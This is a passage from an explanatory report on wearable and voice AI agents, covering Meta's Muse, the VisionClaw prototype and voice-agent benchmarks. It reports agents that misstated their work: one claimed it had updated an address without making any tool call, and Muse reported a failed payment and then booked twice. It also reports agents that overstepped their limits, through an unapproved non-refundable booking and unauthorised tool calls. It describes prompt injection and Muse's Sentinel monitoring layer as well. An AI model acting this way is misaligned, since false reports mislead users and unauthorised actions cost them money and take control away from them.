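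The second is to operate the service's screens as a person would. The agent opens the restaurant's website in a browser and receives a screenshot or a list of the page's buttons and fields. It chooses one thing to click or type, receives the new state of the page, and repeats this until it sees a confirmation. A booking that might take one API call could take a dozen clicks and entries this way.

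According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta's technical account of the system, Meta worked with the providers of popular services to connect Muse to their APIs and wrote detailed instructions for the agent on using each one. Muse can also write its own connector for a service that has an API or accepts typed commands. It uses a browser for everything else.

Screen control lets an agent use more services than APIs do, because companies don't have to give it special access. A small restaurant may have a website but no API, and a large company may open its API only to partners. In both cases, the agent can still try to do whatever a person can do on the website.

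An agent that clicks through web pages breaks more easily than one that uses APIs, because companies design web pages for people and change them without telling developers. A shop can move a button, change "Continue" to "Next", add a pop-up about cookies or ask visitors to prove that they are human. A person hardly notices the first three, but each can make the agent click the wrong thing. Companies usually document their APIs and give notice before changing them.

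Failures on a screen are also harder to recognise. An API normally returns an explicit error, whereas an agent in a browser may mistake a basket page for an order confirmation. If the connection drops just after the agent clicks "Pay" in a browser, it has to check the account for a new order or risk paying twice. Many payment APIs let the software attach a unique number to each request, so that resending it doesn't charge the customer again.

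An API can also let the owner limit the agent more narrowly than a browser does. An email API can permit reading but not sending, and Meta offers Muse's owners that choice. An agent using a browser logged in to the same mailbox can do anything the owner can do there, unless separate software stops it.

When Liu and colleagues used VisionClaw in daily life, the median response took 15.5 seconds if the agent used a browser and 13.4 seconds if it used other tools. Speed may therefore not be the biggest difference between the two, though the comparison is rough because the tasks weren't matched.

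### Battery, heat, bandwidth and small screens

A smart speaker has mains power, home Wi-Fi and plenty of room inside. Glasses have none of these advantages, and the battery is the clearest limit. Yuan and colleagues list a capacity of 160 milliamp-hours for the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta and 248 for the Meta Ray-Ban Display. Phones typically have 4,000 to 5,000. The running time is

hours = capacity in amp-hours × voltage / power in watts

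The larger of those two glasses batteries stores 0.94 watt-hours at about 3.8 volts. It would last under an hour if the camera, radio and processor together drew one watt, and about 19 hours if the glasses were mostly idle and drew a twentieth of a watt. These power figures are only illustrative, but they show why it is so hard to build a wearable that runs its camera and microphone at full power all day.

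Designers therefore try to keep most of the device asleep. Some glasses, including Xiaomi's AI Glasses and the RayNeo V4, use a very low-power chip to listen for the wake word and track movement, and wake the main processor only when it is needed.

A bigger battery would help only up to a point. It puts more weight on the nose and ears, and nearly all the power the electronics use turns into heat next to the wearer's skin, with no fan to remove it. These limits rule out running a large model on the glasses for now. Yuan and colleagues conclude that current wearable processors can't meet the demands of models that handle images, sound and text together, so the glasses do light work locally and send the rest to servers. The agent therefore needs a network connection for anything difficult.

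Sending everything would strain that connection. VisionClaw uploads sound as 16,000 16-bit samples a second, or 256 kilobits a second. The camera delivers 24 images a second, but the software keeps about one and compresses it heavily. If each compressed image takes up 50 kilobytes (an assumed figure), the images add 400 kilobits a second, and an hour of use uploads roughly 300 megabytes. Sending all 24 images each second would take 9.6 megabits a second, which many mobile connections can't sustain for uploads.

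Zhang and colleagues treat these limits as part of the design problem. They define the goal as making the system as useful as possible while keeping delay, energy, heat, privacy risk and social disruption each below a ceiling. A model that does well in a test without those ceilings may do much worse in a device worn on the face.

A small or absent screen affects decisions more than the other limits do. A person can scan eight flights on a phone in a few seconds, but hearing their prices, airlines and departure times takes most of a minute, and by the end the listener has probably forgotten the first. So an agent that reports by voice has to offer a shortlist or a single recommendation, and the model makes more of the choice. Conventional assistants on speakers had the same limit, but people mostly used them to play songs and set timers, where a poor choice mattered little.

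### Muse and the Muse Charm

Meta deals with these limits by putting almost none of the agent on the device. The keychain-sized Charm has front and back cameras, microphones, speakers and a fingerprint sensor. TechSpot describes a side button that wakes the agent and a separate sensor that checks the owner's identity. Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) says a single touch of the sensor wakes the agent, so the two may be one part. Either way, a press avoids the false activations that a wake word causes, and the device doesn't have to listen for a phrase all day, which probably helps it reach the battery life of up to 24 hours that Meta quotes.

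The Charm needs a phone only for setup. Its mobile connection uses Verizon's 5G network, and service is free for the first twelve months. After that, owners need a paid plan, but TechSpot found no listed price for it.

The agent runs in what Meta calls Muse Secure VM. Each owner gets a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, with its own browser, storage and processing power. Sheasha says the phone and web apps connect directly to this machine, and the Charm presumably does too. This design lets Muse keep working on a long task when the Charm's battery is flat. It also puts the owner's files and login details in one place. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse needs to connect to people's email, calendars, finances, health and fitness data, and smart-home apps.

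Meta's engineers assumed that the agent would make mistakes and that attackers would sometimes take control of it through text it reads, such as a web page or an email. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, a model treats outside text or sound as an instruction from its owner. The engineers used software to separate the virtual machine into two parts. The agent, its tools and the owner's working files are in a sealed-off area that Sheasha calls the runtime cell, and the security software runs outside it. Even a program with full administrator rights inside the cell has no such rights over the rest of the machine.

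Suppose the owner photographs a leaking boiler with the Charm and says, "Email this to my landlord." The request would go through the system roughly as follows:

- The agent software in the cell assembles a prompt and sends it out of the virtual machine to the language model, Muse Spark. A safety service outside the cell inspects both the request to the model and its response, looking for signs of prompt injection among other things.
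- The model returns a tool call to send an email. The agent can't send it directly, because every interaction with the outside world goes through a separate process called Sentinel, which the agent can't override.
- The email then reaches an approval step. The Charm's small touchscreen is enough to check an address and a few lines.
- If the owner agrees, the email goes out. The agent uses the owner's login without ever seeing the password. Systems like this commonly have the agent write a stand-in, which software outside the cell replaces with the real password.

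Muse also keeps a list of everything it has done and plans to do, and the owner can read it. A conventional assistant doesn't need anything this elaborate because it can only perform a fixed set of functions.

The design's strength is that it does not depend on the model working correctly. If a malicious web page causes Muse to upload the owner's files, Sentinel can still block the upload. But Sentinel can catch a mistake only if something about the action looks wrong. If the owner has two contacts called Sam and Muse emails the wrong one, the email is a permitted action to a known address, so the owner can stop it only by checking the approval request carefully. Meta calls Sentinel an agent too, so it may rely on a language model for some of its decisions. If so, it will get some of them wrong, although an attacker would have to fool both Muse and Sentinel.

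Isolating each virtual machine does not protect information that owners share with others. Meta suspended Muse's sharing feature after sensitive documents turned up in shared chats, according to TechSpot.

Nearly everything known about the design comes from Meta. Sheasha admits that letting early versions run unattended in the team's own inboxes and calendars did not always go as planned. Meta pays outside researchers who find flaws, up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. The size of that reward suggests that Meta thinks such attacks are difficult but possible. Meta has not published how often Muse completes a task correctly.

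### VisionClaw: how the system works

VisionClaw is less polished than Muse, but much better documented. Liu and colleagues released its code, tested it against two alternatives and then used it themselves for several weeks.

The glasses send sound and images to an app on the owner's phone, and the app passes them to Gemini Live, Google's service for spoken conversation. The service uses a speech-to-speech Gemini model that also accepts images. The team first tried a cascaded system and found the experience significantly worse.

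Gemini handles the conversation but can't do anything else by itself. Its standing instructions describe it as only a voice interface, with a single tool called "execute". When the owner asks for an action, Gemini writes a description of the task, such as "add eggs to my shopping list", and the phone app forwards it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program on the owner's Mac or a rented server. OpenClaw has access to email, files, a calendar and a web browser. It does the work in as many steps as needed and returns the result, which Gemini speaks.

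This arrangement lets a fast model keep up the conversation while a slower agent works. The handover is the weak point, because if Gemini misreads a label, OpenClaw receives a clear instruction to buy the wrong product.

### VisionClaw in the laboratory

Twelve people, nine men and three women with an average age of about 28, did four tasks with each of three systems. The first was VisionClaw. The second was OpenClaw on a phone, which could act but not see, so people had to describe everything to it. The third was the glasses with Gemini Live alone, which could see and answer but not act, so people had to finish each task by hand. The researchers varied the order of the systems and used different receipts, papers and books each time, so that nobody could benefit from having already seen the material.

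The table gives the average time for each task and how many of the twelve people completed it correctly.

| Task | VisionClaw | Agent on a phone | Glasses that only answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a note from a printed receipt | 102 s, 7 of 12 | 128 s, 12 of 12 | 149 s, 12 of 12 |
| Draft an email to the author of a printed paper | 106 s, 10 of 12 | 131 s, 8 of 12 | 216 s, 12 of 12 |
| Check a book's rating and perhaps add it to a cart | 93 s, 12 of 12 | 101 s, 11 of 12 | 89 s, 11 of 12 |
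| Control a smart light bulb | 41 s, 12 of 12 | 32 s, 12 of 12 | 86 s, 12 of 12 |

Liu and colleagues report that, averaged over the four tasks, VisionClaw was 13% faster than the phone agent and 37% faster than the glasses that only answer questions.

The first of those figures is weak evidence, because VisionClaw was not significantly faster than the phone agent on any task and was slower on the light bulb. The p-values, which give the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally fast, ran from 0.41 to 1. With only twelve participants, the study could have missed a modest advantage. People drafted the email and controlled the bulb clearly faster with VisionClaw than with the glasses that only answer questions, which mainly shows that handing over a task can be quicker than doing it by hand.

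VisionClaw also wasn't the most accurate. People completed 41 of 48 tasks correctly with it, 43 with the phone agent and 47 when they did the final steps themselves. These differences could also be due to chance. The receipt task still stands out, because five of twelve attempts failed with VisionClaw and none failed in the other two conditions. The researchers attribute these failures to the difficulty of capturing small print. Keeping just one heavily compressed image a second, because of limits on battery and bandwidth, probably contributed to the wrong notes.

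Participants found VisionClaw less frustrating than the glasses that only answer questions, rating their frustration at 2.6 versus 5.2 on a 20-point scale. The phone agent scored 2.8, so again most of the benefit seems to come from having an agent at all. Several participants complained that the phone agent made them say everything aloud, a problem a camera should solve. Others wanted to check VisionClaw's work, especially emails.

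### VisionClaw in daily life

In February and March 2026, four of the researchers wore VisionClaw while they commuted, cooked, shopped and worked. They made 555 spoken requests over 55 person-days. About 30% were for looking things up, 19% for shopping, 16% for saving information and 14% for email and messages. The rest were for recalling something from the past or controlling devices and software.

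Many requests went well beyond what a conventional assistant could do. While out walking, one researcher asked for a film's showtimes, then asked when they had read the novel it was based on, then asked for similar books and had one added to a wish list. Another asked about a printed paper that had moved out of the camera's view, and the system used an earlier image. Requests led to 3.2 tool executions on average, and one led to 27.

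Only 39% of requests used the smart glasses' camera. For the others, such as a request for a spoken summary of the morning's email, earphones with the same agent might have worked just as well.

The system was also slow, taking a median of 12.2 seconds to respond. The researchers minded less than they would have on a phone, because they could keep walking or brushing their teeth while they waited. Without a screen, though, they often couldn't tell whether the agent was still working or had failed. One compared giving it a command to a "lottery", because nothing indicated in advance which commands would work.

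This study shows what people might do with such a system, but not how well the system would suit the public. The four users had built it, knew its weaknesses and were presumably more patient with it than a customer would be. Liu and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They also call the system "always-on", yet the 25.8 hours of recorded use come to about 28 minutes per person per day. The study didn't test what it is like to wear a working agent from morning to night, and the team still had to solve problems such as short battery life.

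Even these users checked the details on a screen before letting the agent make purchases or email important contacts.

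## How often do voice assistants do what they are asked?

The best figures on how often voice systems complete a task come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. Nearly all test the speech models that OpenAI, Google, xAI and others sell to developers, mostly in simulated customer service calls. None of the benchmarks below tests Alexa+, Siri AI or Gemini for Home as an owner would use them. The evidence on those products is much thinner and comes mainly from reviewers and the makers.

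### The same tasks by text and by voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 customer-service tasks from an existing test of text chatbots into phone calls: 114 to a shop, 114 to a telecoms company and 50 to an airline. In one call, a customer wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw, which may be too hard for her child, for the easiest one available. She also thinks she mistyped her address, and she can't remember the email address on her account. The voice agent has to find the account from her name and postcode, look up the order, make the exchange and check the address.

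A language model writes the customer's lines and a speech synthesiser reads them out. Both sides can talk at once. When the call ends, software checks that the shop's database is in the correct state and that the agent gave the customer the required information. If the order contains the wrong item, the agent fails the task, even if the conversation was pleasant. The score is Pass@1, the share of tasks done correctly in one attempt.

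GPT-5, working by text and with time to reason before each reply, completed 85% of the tasks. Among the voice models, xAI's completed 51%, OpenAI's 49% and Google's 31% when the customer had an American accent, spoke on a quiet line and never interrupted. Those scores fell to 38%, 35% and 26% respectively when the researchers added street noise or a television, gaps in the audio, a range of accents, interruptions, and remarks to other people in the room.

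So task completion fell more in the move from text to clear speech than it did when noise and interruptions were added. Much of the first drop probably happened because models on a live call have little time to reason. GPT-4.1, a text model that answers without reasoning first, completed only 54% of the same tasks, about as many as the best voice model did on a clear line.

Two people reviewed 91 failed calls to find the first serious mistake in each. The simulated customer made it in 14 of them. In the other 77, the most common cause was faulty reasoning by the agent (29 calls), followed by mishearing (26). Mishearing did the most damage at the start of a call, because an agent that gets a name or email address wrong can't access the customer's account. Some agents got these details wrong even when the customer spelled them out. Some also reported work they hadn't done. One told a customer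 "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call.

The models also had different conversational faults. OpenAI's model replied fastest, in 0.9 seconds on average, but it correctly ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks meant for someone else. xAI's model ignored more of them, but it interrupted the customer 84 times per 100 turns. Either fault would be annoying in a kitchen, where much of the speech an assistant can hear isn't addressed to it.

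### How far the scores rose during 2026

The March figures are already out of date. Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents and employs most of the people who built τ-Voice, tracks the best score under the noisy conditions in its *τ-voice* post. That score rose from 30% for an August 2025 OpenAI model to 67% for xAI's April 2026 model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. Sierra credits the latest jump, 29 percentage points in about two months, to a speech model that reasons.

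By October the best score was 82%. The table gives some of the public leaderboard results that Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Jarvis*, along with those of their own system. Each figure is an average over the shop, airline and telecoms tasks.

| System | Design | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1 with GPT-6 Astra | Fast speech model, with a reasoning model behind it | 81.7% |
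| Pine Voice Preview | Same | 75.4% |
| Jarvis-Audio | Same, with a small open speech model | 69.2% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | One speech model | 67.3% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | One speech model | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | One speech model | 43.9% |
| GPT-Realtime 2 | One speech model | 42.4% |
| LiveKit pipeline with GPT-4.1 | Cascaded system | 31.2% |

Like VisionClaw, the top systems use a fast model to keep up the conversation while a slower one carries out the task. The best of them now comes close to the 85% that text models reached, although those text models are older. Newer versions don't always score higher. For example, version 2.0 of xAI's model scored lower than version 1.0.

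Splitting the work between two models creates a new kind of mistake, because the owner can change a request while the slower model is still carrying it out. In an example from Wang and colleagues, someone asks for a browser game and a plan for snacks, then says, "make it sixty dollars." The system has to apply the new budget to the snacks and discard any result for the old budget that arrives afterward.

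Their program, Jarvis, keeps a numbered record of every version of every task. Ordinary software lists possible changes, such as "revise version 1 of the snack plan", and a small decision model picks one. If the model is less than 80% confident, Jarvis leaves the existing tasks alone and either answers or asks the user what they meant. The software also blocks any change to a version that the user has already replaced, and it marks an answer as delivered only after the user has heard all of it.

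To see how much this helped, the researchers replaced Jarvis with a rival program, Qwen Audio Agent, and kept the same speech and reasoning models. The system completed 192 of the 278 τ-Voice tasks with Jarvis and 29 with the rival. However, they had built Jarvis mainly for the speech model used in that test. With two other speech models, Jarvis raised the count from 29 to 38 and from 2 to 33. Better coordination helped with all three speech models, but the system still failed most tasks with two of them.

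Scores also depend on who runs the test. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news article from May, reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis measured 52.1% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which scores 67.3% on the public leaderboard. The two figures for GPT-Realtime 2 are much closer, at 39.8% and 42.4%. Grok's 15-point gap is wider than most gaps between neighbours in the table, so small differences in rank mean little.

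### Hesitations and changes of mind

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real people instead of the synthetic customer voices in τ-Voice. Twelve people, including native speakers of Korean and Russian, recorded 100 requests in English, nearly all with the microphones built into their everyday devices. They spoke from a description of a situation instead of reading a script, so the recordings have the "um"s, pauses and false starts of ordinary speech. Many of the requests need several tool calls in sequence, such as searching for a flight and then booking it. A system passes only if it makes exactly the expected calls with the right details.

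In April, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime did best of six systems, passing 60% of the requests. Gemini Live 3.1 passed 54%, and the lowest score was 41%. With 100 recordings, chance could move each score by about ten points in either direction, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Difficulty had a much clearer effect. GPT-Realtime passed 75% of the easy requests and 43% of the hard ones, and xAI's Grok fell from 58% to 20%. In October, Wang and colleagues reported that Jarvis scored 69% on the same recordings.

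Most of the systems had trouble when speakers changed their minds. In one recording, the speaker asks for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changes the city to Milan and the date to June 3. Only GPT-Realtime got everything right. Gemini Live 3.1 started its search more than two seconds before the speaker finished, and it searched for Rome. Starting early is one way to reduce delay, but here it led to the wrong search. Searching for the wrong city does no harm, but booking the wrong flight would cost the user money.

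GPT-Realtime passed on 59% of all the recordings with a correction of this kind. The cascaded system passed on 18%, although Lin and colleagues say both systems use the same underlying language model. They attribute the gap to the speech recogniser, which may finish its transcript before the correction arrives, so that the language model never receives it. Each percentage is based on about twenty recordings, but the difference is large and supports the argument that speech-to-speech models can handle interruptions and corrections better.

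Gemini Live 3.1 also gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 requests, including nearly half of the hard ones. In most of those cases it had still made tool calls. A user who hears nothing is likely to ask again, which may result in two bookings if the first request went through.

The systems were also slow. On average, they took 4 to 10 seconds after the request ended to give the information the speaker wanted, even though the researchers' mock services answered instantly. The cascaded system took longest, but it was the only one that replied every time.

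### One success and three in a row

Pass@1 measures a single attempt, but people ask an assistant for the same things week after week. Pass^k is more useful to them because it measures the share of tasks that a system does correctly in all k attempts.

Suppose an assistant has a 49% chance of correctly rearranging a delivery, and each attempt is like a fresh toss of a slightly unfair coin. The chance of three successes in a row is

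0.49 × 0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. For five in a row it is under 3%.

The 49% figure is the best Pass@1 in *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from August that tested five speech models in 3,825 simulated conversations. Most were calls to a bank, an insurer, a travel platform, a healthcare company or a logistics company. In the rest, the model guided a pedestrian through city streets. The researchers ran every scenario five times with each model, which let them measure repeated success directly.

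Pass^3 is the share of groups of three attempts in which all three succeed, averaged over all the scenarios. Five attempts at a scenario contain ten different groups of three. All ten groups are complete successes if all five attempts succeed, compared with four groups if four attempts succeed, one if three succeed, and none if fewer succeed.

| Model | Pass@1 | Three in a row, if attempts were independent | Measured Pass^3 |
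|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 49% | 12% | about 26% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 43% | 8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 40% | 6% | 17% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 19% | under 1% | 6% |

Every model succeeded three times in a row much more often than the coin-toss calculation predicts, because failures cluster in particular scenarios. In the extreme case, if a model always succeeded at half of its tasks and always failed at the other half, its Pass@1 and Pass^3 would both be 50%. The real models fall between this extreme and the coin-toss prediction.

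Grok's measured score for five successes in a row on the same scenario is 15%. Dividing that by its score for three in a row shows that, after three successes, the next two attempts both succeed about 58% of the time, compared with 24% if attempts were independent. Owners can therefore learn which requests their assistant handles well, as they did with conventional assistants. But even after three successes, at least one of the next two attempts fails about 42% of the time, a failure rate people would not accept from a light switch.

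Asking again helps less than it would if attempts were independent. In that case, Grok would succeed at least once in three tries on 87% of the scenarios, but the measured figure is 69%. Some of the repeated failures may come from the test itself, because each scenario uses the same synthetic voice in all five runs, and a model that can't make out that voice will fail every time.

Scores varied as much by the subject of the call as by model. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 20% of its banking calls and 67% of its travel calls. The models still misheard about 17% of the details that callers gave to prove their identity. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest error rate, at 10%.

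The street scenarios are the closest to what someone might ask of a pair of earphones or glasses. The model has a map and the walker's approximate position, but it doesn't know which way the walker is facing, and it has to lead them to a particular entrance by speech alone. Grok did this efficiently enough to pass in 53% of the noisy runs and Gemini in 49%. When unmapped roadworks blocked the obvious routes, no model passed more than 27%. In failed runs, the walker usually ran out of time, after up to twenty simulated minutes, often because the model had lost track of their direction. Walkers hardly ever ended up at the wrong place. A phone's compass would help the model track direction, so a finished navigation product should do better than these models.

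A benchmark that scores only the final state of a company's records, or only how smoothly an assistant converses, can make the assistant look far more capable than it is. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic passed only about 1% of the scenarios, yet in four of the five types of service call it left the records in the correct state between 34% and 42% of the time. In many of those calls the right response was to refuse the request, so a model that did nothing left the records correct. Nova 2 Sonic also held a reasonably smooth conversation.

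Bhosale and colleagues also swapped the language model that plays the caller while keeping GPT-Realtime-2.1 as the agent. The agent's Pass@1 on the sample they used ranged from 27% to 58%. A figure such as 49% is therefore useful for comparing models within the same simulated test, but it is a poor forecast of how often a model would satisfy a real caller.

### Accents and unusual speech

An average can also hide large differences between speakers. Ray and colleagues measured these differences on τ-Voice's 114 shop tasks by adding one difficulty at a time to the clear calls.

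| Calls to the shop | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American accents, quiet line, no interruptions | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise and poor audio | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and stray remarks | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With all of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents made almost no difference to Google's model, but OpenAI's lost 11 points and xAI's lost 18, which is well over a third of the tasks it had been completing. xAI's model did slightly better than Google's on the clear calls, so a buyer who tested both with only American voices would have picked the one that worked much worse for callers with other accents.

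The exact sizes are less certain than the pattern. xAI's model did better with every difficulty combined (39%) than with accents alone (30%), and interruptions seemed to improve its score. Both results are probably due to chance. The voices are also synthetic, and accent is not the only difference between them. The five callers are an American woman in her eighties and people from Bangladesh, China, Senegal and India. Some were synthesised to sound hurried or distracted, and one to sound far away, so pace or distance may account for part of the 18 points.

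Volume can matter too. In DuplexWorld, one synthetic voice failed to get any response in 27 sessions when the speech-detection software was at its default setting. The researchers largely fixed the problem before the scored tests by making the detector more sensitive, without retraining a model. But a real person whose voice falls below a detector's threshold gets no response and can't change the setting.

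All three models have successors, but the overall τ-Voice scores don't show whether the gaps between accents have shrunk. Testing with real recordings from many speakers would be a more reliable way to find out than testing with synthetic speech.

Voice assistants can also have trouble with speech that differs from typical speech in ways other than accent. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) follows one adult with Down syndrome who used Alexa at home for nine months. The participant used it for entertainment, information and daily routines, and over time began to greet it and ask it questions out of curiosity. Alexa handled the participant's speech less well than typical speech, needed requests to be worded in particular ways, and failed to keep track of the conversation from one turn to the next. A study of one person can't give an error rate, but it does show that someone can get a good deal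 of use from an assistant that often misunderstands them, partly by adapting their speech to it.

A language-model assistant should handle wording and context better, but it may not recognise speech any better. If the recogniser turns "lamp" into "lamb", a better language model can sometimes infer the right word from context, but it can't infer a surname or an account number that way.

### Several people and one assistant

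A whole family may talk to a kitchen speaker, whereas a phone call has only one customer. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published by a separate team at the end of November, tests how some of the newest speech models handle groups. Simulated people, each with their own aims and permissions, share one voice agent and talk over each other. In one example, a family is driving to the airport. A parent has to be there before ten, and a child asks to stop at a park. The agent has to check whether there is time and get the parent's approval before it changes the route.

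A session counts as a success only if the agent handles everyone's requests properly, including those it should refuse, and doesn't reveal private information. When the agents had tools, GPT-Realtime-2 succeeded in 65.4% of sessions, Gemini 3.8 Live in 65.0%, Grok Voice 3.0 in 57.6% and ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0 in 50.0%. The success rates of these four models were roughly 20% to 30% lower, in relative terms, with four to seven people than with two or three.

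The tools relied on the agent to state who was making each request, and the agents often got this wrong, even in some sessions that were counted as successes. In one restaurant scene, a guest called Cameron asked how many people the booking was for, and Gemini looked it up as though another guest, Avery, had asked. It also refused to let a third guest pay separately for their own food, although that guest was entitled to. Depending on the model, between 22% and 72% of sessions included at least one tool call that was unauthorised or in the wrong person's name. If those sessions count as failures, the success rate drops to 52.5% for GPT-Realtime-2 and 26.0% for Seeduplex.

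These scores aren't directly comparable with those from τ-Voice, because the tasks and the rules for passing are different. They do suggest that the 82% at the top of the τ-Voice leaderboard overstates how well an assistant would do in a shared room. The weakness is also new, since a conventional assistant that hears "turn off the lights" turns them off without having to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

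### Alexa+, Siri AI and Gemini for Home

None of these percentages measures the success rate of a home assistant. Amazon has built parts of Nova Sonic into Alexa+, for example, but Alexa+ also relies on other models and on ordinary software, so its success rate can't be inferred from Nova 2 Sonic's 1% in DuplexWorld. Most household requests are also far simpler than a disputed insurance claim.

The benchmarks can't show whether the new assistants are more or less dependable than the old ones. A conventional assistant would fail almost every τ-Voice task because it has no functions for requests such as exchanging a jigsaw. τ-Voice also leaves out the timer and lamp commands that conventional assistants handle well, and an owner would notice a decline in those first.

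*MIST*, published in May 2026, tested whether models avoid acting on spoken smart-home commands when they shouldn't. If a user says "turn on the lamp" in a room with two lamps, for example, the model should ask which one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, failed to ask in 93.3% of ambiguous cases, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to ask in 10.6%. When a request named a device that the home didn't have, all the Gemini 2.5 models responded wrongly more than 70% of the time, often by trying to carry out the command anyway.

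The result for the small model matters because makers want small models for speed. Using a small model may make the assistant respond faster to "turn on the lamp" but also make it more likely to guess which lamp. However, Gemini 2.5 is now an old family and may not be what runs in Gemini for Home. A simple software check on tool calls can also catch devices that don't exist.

Most of the evidence on finished products is anecdotal. Viticci's detailed reviews of Siri AI draw on several months of use. A careful reviewer can establish that a feature exists and find where it tends to fail. But Viticci's finding that Siri could often set several timers at once might mean it succeeded 70% of the time or 95%, and that difference determines whether a timer is useful or a nuisance. Reviewers also tend to try ambitious requests, speak clearly and own recent phones.

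The clearest signs of trouble with Gemini for Home are the October and November fixes that Oberoi and Keverenge reported. Owners had presumably been having trouble with timers, follow-up commands and stopping media, much of which Google Assistant had handled for years. The reports give good reason to think the product is faster and more reliable than it was in the summer, but a list of fixes doesn't show how many commands used to fail or how many still do. Google's speed gains aren't evidence of accuracy either, because a faster response would count as an improvement even if it turned on the wrong lamp.

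There is even less evidence about how reliably wearable agents do what they are asked. The laboratory trial of VisionClaw tested a research prototype on only four tasks. Many wearable agents will rely on live speech models like the ones in these benchmarks, and people will use them on streets at least as noisy as the simulated ones. These agents will also have permission to take actions with greater consequences than switching on a lamp.

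## What goes wrong when a wearable agent acts or speaks up on its own?

If an agent takes a wrong action, someone may have to cancel an order, apologise to a friend or pay for a hotel room. Acting is also harder than answering, because the agent has to work out what the owner is referring to, notice anything that has changed since it last checked, and judge whether the next step is reversible.

### Reordering a bag of coffee

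Suppose someone wearing glasses with a built-in AI agent holds up an empty coffee bag and says, "Get me more of this." The agent might take ten steps to buy more coffee, and it can go wrong at each one.

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| 1. Work out what "this" means | The owner wants any decent coffee, but the agent insists on this brand, which is out of stock |
| 2. Read the label | The agent misreads the small print and takes the coffee for decaf |
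| 3. Find the product in a shop | It picks ground coffee instead of whole beans |
| 4. Choose the size | It picks a kilogram, although the bag held 250 grams |
| 5. Check whether more is coming | The owner's partner ordered some yesterday from another account |
| 6. Check the price | The price has doubled since the last order |
| 7. Choose the address | The shop still has the owner's old flat on file |
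| 8. Choose the type of purchase | The page preselects a monthly subscription |
| 9. Pay | The connection drops and the agent pays twice |
| 10. Report back | The agent announces an order that is still sitting in the basket |

Engineers call the first step grounding, which means linking a word to the thing it refers to. A conventional assistant mostly avoids the problem by making the owner name the product. A camera lets the owner say "this" instead, but it also shows the mug, the grinder and the shopping list on the fridge. The owner's gaze, hands and recent remarks help the agent work out which object "this" means, and if they don't, the agent should ask.

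Grounding is even harder when the owner says nothing, because the agent must also decide whether there is a request at all. If the glasses see the empty coffee bag in the bin, the agent might reorder the coffee even though the owner disliked it, is giving up caffeine, or is standing in a colleague's kitchen.

Steps 5 and 6 go wrong because the agent's information is out of date, a risk that Zhang and colleagues also point out. The situation can also change during the task. If the agent waits an hour for approval, the owner may buy a bag on the way home, so the agent should check again just before paying.

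Whether the owner can undo a step often depends on details that are easy to miss. The owner can freely empty a shopping basket, and many shops allow cancellations within an hour or so, but the owner can't take back a message that a friend has read. Two hotel rooms may have the same "Book" button but opposite refund terms. Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, mentions a Meta employee who reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

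Something like the error in step 9 may already have happened. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026) summarises a journalist's attempt to book two nights at a California hotel. Muse said the payment had failed, although it had gone through. When the journalist showed it a screenshot of the charge, Muse gave a confirmation number, but it had booked the stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one booking. The summary was machine-written from an article in The Information and published without human review, so the details may be wrong.

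### Ten steps at 95% each

Small error rates add up here as they did in the request about the run. If the agent gets each of the ten steps right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of a correct order is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An agent that is right 19 times out of 20 at every step would still get four orders in ten wrong.

Checking improves this a good deal if the agent can recover from what the check finds. Let p be the chance of getting a step right and c the share of errors that the check catches. If the agent tries once more after each error it catches, the chance of getting the step right becomes

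p + (1 − p) × c × p

With p at 95% and c at 80%, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time. The table shows what happens to the whole order.

| Checking after each step | Chance that the whole order is right |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Catches half of the errors | 77% |
| Catches 80% of the errors | 89% |
| Catches 80%, but the agent can't redo two of the steps | 82% |

These figures probably overstate how much checking helps. They are based on the assumptions that the check never rejects a correct result and that the second attempt is as good as the first. A model that misread a blurred label will probably misread it again if it only looks at the same image. Comparing the label with the receipt from the last order would be a much better check, because the receipt isn't blurred. Real errors also tend to cluster in particular tasks, as they did in the spoken-task benchmarks.

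If the owner checks each order once, just before payment, and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, the agent still gets only 60% of orders right. But wrong deliveries fall from 40% of orders to 8%, and the other 32% end in a cancelled basket. Most people would much rather have a cancelled basket than a wrong delivery, so a buyer can't judge how much trouble an agent will cause from its completion rate alone.

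### Deciding when to speak

Proactive behaviour starts with a trigger, such as a time of day, a new email or a change in the camera's view. The software then gives a model the context and prompts it to decide whether anything is worth saying. In a good system, the model can routinely answer "nothing".

A simple rule is to speak only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. If p is the chance that the owner wants the message, b is its benefit if they do, and c is the cost of interrupting them if they don't, the agent should speak when

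p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c)

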